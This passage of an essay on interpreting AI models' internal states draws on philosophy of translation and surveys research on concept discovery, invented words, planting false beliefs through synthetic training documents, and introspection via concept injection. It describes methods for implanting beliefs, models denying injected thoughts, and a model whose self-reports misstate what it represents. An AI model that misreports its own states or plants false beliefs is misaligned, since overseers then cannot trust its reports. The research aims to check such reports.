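So far, the owner has started with a question in English and looked for the matching state. But a state may have no matching sentence. Goldwasser and colleagues' mermaid would have this problem if the whales discussed their sonar. With no English words for what they said, she might write only "(something about echolocation)". Goldwasser and colleagues think a better description might be possible, because some people blind from birth understand verbs of seeing as accurately as sighted people do. People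 can apparently learn a good deal about an unfamiliar sense from how others talk about it.

Chalmers expects a similar problem with AI. A mouse's brain contains something like a map of its surroundings, which can be accurate or inaccurate but isn't built like a sentence. A list of sentences about where everything is would leave out much of what the map shows. He suggests describing such contents as, for example, spatial structures or the set of possible situations they fit. He also thinks that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI systems, and that researchers may have to devise new kinds of attitude to describe them.

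Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may use ideas that no person has thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas by searching for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the moves it preferred from weaker ones it had considered.

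They then compared AlphaZero's games with human ones and discarded directions that seemed too close to what people already do. To test whether each remaining concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same type. If the weaker version didn't improve, they dropped the concept.

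Finally, the researchers tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's leading grandmasters. Each player attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. They learned from positions and moves, without definitions, and all four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. With so few players, some of the improvement might have come from practice or luck, but the result suggests that people can pick up at least part of what a network has learned without first having a word for it.

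### Inventing new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should invent words for the concepts that models use. To teach a language model a new word, they add an entry for it to the table that converts words into numbers, then adjust only that entry's numbers until the word has the intended effect. In one demonstration, a new word controlled the length of the model's answers.

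Training a new word leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the word, unlike a powerful probe, can only bring out something the model could already do. But the word's effect doesn't show that the model was already using the concept, since the right input might produce behavior that would never otherwise occur.

A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), asked models to explain their new words in English. The researchers then put each explanation in a prompt in place of the word to see whether it had the same effect. Some explanations passed this test but made no sense to people. For example, a model that had learned a word for very short answers gave "lack" as a synonym, and asking it for a "lack" answer did make its answers shorter.

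For the model, "lack" is a good translation of the new word, but a person who took that explanation at face value would have learned something false. Lewis's separation of Karl's language from the interpreter's matters here. The explanation passed a test of its effect on the model, but testing it on people as well would have caught the problem.

### Does a longer dictionary count as translation?

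Strictly speaking, translating a text means putting it into a language that already exists. But people have long borrowed foreign words when their own language lacked one. English speakers took "schadenfreude" from German, and anyone who knows the word can now say that someone feels it. If borrowing counts as translation, adding a word for one of AlphaZero's concepts could count too.

Coining a new word can't always count as translation, or translation would be trivial. An interpreter could name the 4,071st direction in a network "blorp" and report that blorp is active whenever that direction is. The report would be accurate but would mean nothing to anyone. For "blorp" to be a useful addition to English, people would have to be able to do more with it, such as recognize new cases without looking at the network, as the grandmasters may have learned to do, or know what usually follows from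 it.

Even then, several meanings could fit what people have learned, because a few dozen chess positions can illustrate many different concepts, just as every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If two grandmasters studied the same positions and later disagreed about whether the concept applied to a new one, AlphaZero's activations could show whose answer matched the network's. The meaning of a borrowed word is therefore easier to settle than that of "diamond", because people introduced the word to name something in the network and can use the network as the standard for where it applies.

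The vault's owner can't defer in this way. "Is the diamond in the vault?" is a question in her own language, and the answer has to fit what she means by it. The intended map *c* discards most of what the AI represents in order to give her that answer. New words could recover some of what it leaves out. For example, the predictor might have a single state for a type of tampering that people have never noticed. If "blorp" named that state, and the diamond was missing every time someone checked after a report of blorp, the owner would have good reason to open the vault after the next report. She wouldn't need an English description of the tampering, but she would need those checks to learn how well reports of blorp predict a missing diamond.

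## Evidence from training, planted beliefs and the model's own reports

The owner has sources of evidence besides opening the vault. Engineers may have a record of how a network's states developed during training. They can train a belief they choose into a model and check whether a readout detects it. If the model speaks English, they can also ask it what it believes. Quine's linguist had no record of how the villagers learned their words, and no villager who spoke English, so engineers might be able to rule out translations that she couldn't.

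### What training selected a state to do

According to causal theories of content, a state means whatever normally causes it. Davidson relied on this idea when he argued that our most basic beliefs are about their usual causes. The simplest version makes mistakes impossible, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, if real diamonds and recordings of diamonds both cause the same state in the vault predictor, the state means "a diamond or a recording of one", which is true even while a thief is playing the recording.

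Teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan and others developed in the 1980s, explain mistakes in terms of function. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts evolved by keeping animals alive that way. On these theories, a state means what it had to track in the past for evolution or learning to preserve it. A frog snaps at small dark pellets as well as flies. The state that triggers the snap can still mean "fly", because catching flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. But those flies were also food and small dark moving things, so the same history seems to fit those translations too.

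In a neural network, training selects by keeping changes that reduce the loss. Suppose engineers trained the vault predictor on 1,000 clips. In 200 of them, a guard stands in front of the pedestal for a while, and in 20 of those he pockets the diamond. One of the predictor's states tracks the diamond behind him, perhaps by detecting the movement of his arm. The table shows when three translations of that state would be true.

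| Situation | Training clips | "The camera shows a diamond" | "The camera will show a diamond when nobody is in the way" | "The diamond is on the pedestal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in plain view | 800 | True | True | True |
| Guard in front of the diamond | 180 | False | True | True |
| Guard in front, diamond in his pocket | 20 | False | False | False |
| Diamond gone, camera playing a recording | 0 | True | True | False |

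The training history counts against "the camera shows a diamond", since a state that recorded only the current picture wouldn't have helped predict what appears when the guard steps aside. It doesn't decide between the other two translations, which agree on every clip. The loss measured only how well the model predicted what the camera would show. A defender of the teleological theory could say that the state's function is to track the diamond, since the predictions came out right because the diamond was there, but they also came out right because the camera was going to show one.

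Engineers can improve the evidence by changing the model's training history, for example by adding clips in which a recording cuts out and reveals an empty pedestal. These clips would rule out the translation "the camera will show a diamond when nobody is in the way", but they might not rule out a more complicated one about what the camera will eventually show.

A term's history can also help show what it refers to. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846 and other people passed it on. Engineers could trace a network's terms similarly by saving copies of the network throughout training. If they know the next batch of data introduces cats, they can look for a new cat-detecting circuit soon afterwards, while the network is still fairly simple, and follow it through later copies. People couldn't do this by hand for a large network, so they would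 have to train a readout to do most of it.

A state's function can change. It might at first track a bright spot on the pedestal, and come to track the diamond only after the guard clips. A readout that kept the original label would then be wrong. The network might also reorganize many of its states at once. An interpreter would still need to test what each state does now.

### Words inherited from people

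A language model's words have a much longer history than its activations. Some skeptics argue that a system trained only on strings of symbols can't refer to anything, because the strings alone don't determine what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that reference depends on having the right history, not on what a speaker knows or has experienced.

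*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye, 2025) adapts an example from Mandelkern and Linzen. Lucy first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can get its names in the same way, since its training text consists of words that people had already used to refer to things.

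If they are right, "the diamond" in a model's output refers to the diamond and not to the pedestal, which rules out Putnam's permutations for the output. But an engineer still wouldn't know which activation to pair with "the diamond", or whether the model believes the sentences it produces.

Hattangadi and Schoubye think the outputs have no meaning at all. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", she may be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and they argue that her intention determines which. Borrowing a name also requires an intention. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so doesn't use it to refer to the emperor. They argue that language models can't have such intentions, partly because a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about.

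That is true only of the model's first step. Later layers combine those numbers with information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. It is harder to say whether this difference could amount to an intention. The dispute may matter little to the vault's owner, because Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from outputs that are, strictly speaking, meaningless.

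The idea that models inherit reference is also incomplete. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) first defends the view that models are like photocopiers. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the copier has no beliefs. Even a new sentence can inherit its meaning. If a program replaces "Shakespeare" with "Plato" in "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful.

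But models can also coin names. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became paranoid, and was executed after the Reign of Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had ever called him that, so the model can't have inherited the reference.

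Lederman and Mahowald argue that the name's reference doesn't come from the user's intentions either, because a program generating random prompts could produce the same request by chance, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. If readers supplied the reference by how they understand the text, a frog that croaked something like "rain" before wet nights would be speaking English. Interpretationists have a simpler explanation. They hold that the model intended to refer to Robespierre because its behavior makes sense if it had that intention.

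A coined name puts the interpreter back in the linguist's position, because she can't look up how other people use "Marion Starlight". Much of the description also fits Robespierre's ally Saint-Just, who died on the same day, so she would have to ask more questions or check whether the model was using its representation of Robespierre or of Saint-Just.

### Planting a belief

Engineers usually have no independent record of what a model believes, so they can't tell whether a readout is right. They try to create such a record by planting a belief. Quirky models learned to give wrong answers, but planting is meant to make the model believe them.

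In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false claims in the language model Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. One was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They compared this with stating the claim in a persuasive prompt and with editing the weights that store a particular fact, which both take less computation.

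They then measured how deeply the model held each claim, drawing partly on Herrmann and Levinstein's work on standards for belief. They checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue against the claim. They also applied truth probes.

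Training on documents worked well for most of the claims. The models applied them to related questions and usually defended them under pressure. The most implausible claims were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. Editing the weights mostly failed. Prompted models used the claims but often gave them up when challenged.

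The truth probes did not detect this last difference. Slocum and colleagues trained them on ordinary true and false statements and counted a success only if a probe classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false. By this measure, prompting worked well for most kinds of claim, much as training did. The probe results don't show whether a prompted model believed the claim briefly and then changed its mind or was just playing along.

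In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that separates planted falsehoods from true statements. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and added 20 subjects with no planted claims. They then repeatedly trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

| Kind of planted claim | Example | Did the probe recognize it as false? |
|---|---|---|
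| Obviously false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |
| Subtly false | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| False report of an event before the model's training data ended | A golfer turned down an offer in 2022 that he really accepted | In two cases out of five |
| False report of a later event | Indonesia withdrew its application to join a group of countries in January 2025 | No |

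Even where the probe succeeded, the model may have believed the claim. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on a feature for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have recognized their style.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim before each document. They used a different readout, counting how often the model acted on a new claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

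These figures don't show that the model believes the claims, since it might only have learned to follow the marked text without mentioning it. Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a Jacobian lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they make the model more likely to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false claim. In a model trained on documents about one false claim, they were about as rare for that claim as when a model recalls a true fact, but they still appeared for other false claims. The model trained on many claims treated new false claims in the marked text much like true ones.

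This is better evidence than behavior alone, because the researchers fitted the lens to ordinary text from the original model and didn't train it on anyone's judgments of truth. But it doesn't rule out another translation, that the model goes along with the claim without assessing it, because such a model might also have no state corresponding to "false". For claims about the model's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it, Sutradhar and Roger measured only behavior and don't claim to have produced belief.

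### What success on planted beliefs leaves open

A test with a planted belief can show that a readout fails. If engineers have good evidence that a model believes cakes bake at 450°F and the readout reports 350°F, something is wrong with the readout. A correct report is harder to interpret, because several wrong readouts could also produce it.

One of them, the human simulator, reports what people think. In one example training text from Slocum and colleagues, professional bakers all agree on baking cakes at 450°F. A model trained on such texts would learn something false about both cakes and bakers, so a human simulator would pass the test. Engineers could separate the two by planting a claim that most people in the documents get wrong.

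| What the documents describe | Readout of the model's own belief | Readout of what bakers think |
|---|---|---|
| 450°F is best, and bakers know it | 450°F | 450°F |
| 450°F is best, but bakers wrongly use 350°F | 450°F | 350°F |

Planted beliefs may also be unusually easy to find. Slocum and colleagues found that training on the synthetic documents alone made models bring up the planted subject when answering loosely related questions. When asked to name something false they had recently learned, the models sometimes gave the planted claim. But they gave it about as often when asked for something true, so they seemed to be retrieving whatever was most prominent. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced the effect, as did starting each synthetic document with a special marker. A belief a model forms gradually from scattered evidence might never be so prominent.

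The greatest difference is that a planted belief starts as an English sentence, so the engineers have a translation to check against. A readout could recover every planted sentence and still give no good translation of a state like "blorp", which tracked a type of tampering that people had never noticed. A harder test would be to plant a belief without words, for example by training a predictor on footage in which the researchers had secretly made one kind of flicker precede thefts. They would know what pattern the predictor had learned but would still have to decide how to describe it.

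### Could the model be its own interpreter?

Quine thought that even a bilingual villager could not settle what "gavagai" means by translating it for the linguist. He granted that she has a definite way of pairing the sentences of her two languages, and even that something in her nervous system fixes it. But another bilingual could speak each language exactly as she does and still translate between them differently. He held that if one translated "gavagai" as "rabbit" and the other as "rabbit part", there would be no fact about which of them was right.

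A language model's fluency in English doesn't show that it can translate its own activations into English. People who speak English can't read their own neurons, and a model may be no better at reading its activations. Its reports may just repeat self-descriptions by people and machines in its training data. They are useful evidence about its beliefs only if they depend on its internal states.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing the states. To get a vector for a concept such as bread, he asked a model about bread, recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything and what the thought was about.

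He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from reading its own answer. He also wanted to rule out the possibility that the injection had only made the model more likely to say the word. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" without having recognized anything. To report that it has noticed an injection, the model needs the extra step of recognizing one.

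Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in the 100 trials without one. In one of the odder failures, it denied noticing a thought after an injection of "ocean", but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When he also injected the bread vector before that point, the model tended to accept the word as its own. It was apparently using its earlier activations as evidence of what it had intended.

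### Noticing a thought without knowing what it is

Later work suggests that models are better at detecting an injection than at identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. One of them, Qwen3-235B, detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but never identified more than 14% correctly. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". The wrong guesses seemed unrelated to the injected concept.

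Injections also made the model answer yes to some strange questions. With one injection setting, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think it does detect something but can't tell what it is. When it names the injected concept, the injection may simply have made that word more likely.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports this with evidence from inside the network. In the model Gemma 3 27B, noticing an injected concept and naming it relied on largely separate mechanisms in different layers. Before Gemma was trained to be an assistant, it could not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. In copies of another model saved during training, this ability appeared when the model began training on comparisons between better and worse answers. When the researchers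 removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, it noticed 64% of injections instead of 11%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7%. Gemma had apparently learned to deny having thoughts, so a denial is weak evidence that a state is absent.

A report that "something unusual is happening" rules out very few translations. It might lead the owner to check the vault, but it doesn't show whether the diamond is gone or the footage is strange. The experiments also use concepts that start as English words. Researchers have done little to study concepts that have no human description, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Lindsey came close when he injected the reverse of each concept vector, which has no obvious meaning. With a stronger injection, the model detected these about as often as the original vectors, and it named things such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey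 had no way to check those answers and suspects that the model made them up.

### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to answer questions about a network's workings and tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can. In one task, the explainer had to predict how the network's answer would change if researchers replaced some of its activations. In another, it had to predict whether the network would change its answer to a multiple-choice question if they removed a hint. The table shows how often explanations of Qwen3-8B were exactly right.

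| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after the same training | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B, without training | 5% | 9% |

The model reported poorly on itself before it was trained to do so, but it learned the task faster and better than an outsider. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found a related advantage without special training. A model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its behavior better than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answers.

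This advantage may come from similarity rather than a model's special access to itself. In a third task, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what activates particular features of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions, but an earlier version, Llama 3 8B, scored 77. Qwen3-8B scored 70. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 64, or 74 if the researchers first trained a map between the two models' activations. A model seems to explain a network well if their activations are similar, even if the network is not the model itself.

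The tasks also differ in where the right answers come from. For replaced activations and removed hints, the researchers ran the experiment and recorded what the network did. For features, they used descriptions from automated interpretability tools. Training on those descriptions teaches a model to translate as the tools do, including their mistakes.

### Does Quine's objection apply?

Quine's two bilinguals differ only in how they translate. Similarly, suppose two copies of a language model each run a vault. They use English in the same way, except that when a certain internal state is active, one reports "I think the diamond is safe" and the other reports "I think the diamond is gone". If they acted alike in everything else and behavior were our only evidence, we might be unable to tell which report was right.

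In a network, researchers can find the state and change it. If activating it makes both copies call the police and stop predicting that the diamond will reappear, this supports translating the state as "gone", and the copy that reports "safe" is probably misreporting its own state. Researchers can therefore test a bilingual's way of pairing sentences as they would any other proposed translation. Such tests can't distinguish "the diamond is gone" from "the undetached diamond parts are gone", because both predict the same effects. Quine's objection still holds for that choice, but both translations give the owner the same answer about whether the diamond is still there.

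A more practical worry is that training can make the model's self-reports unreliable. If people reward it for saying "I think the diamond is safe" whenever the footage looks normal, its self-reports will tend to become those of a human simulator, even if it internally represents more than the footage shows. Concept injection offers a partial check. Engineers could use thefts they have discovered to find a state that seems to represent a missing diamond, activate it while the footage looks normal, and ask the model where the diamond is. If the model calls the police but still says the diamond is safe, its answer doesn't come from the state that guides its actions.
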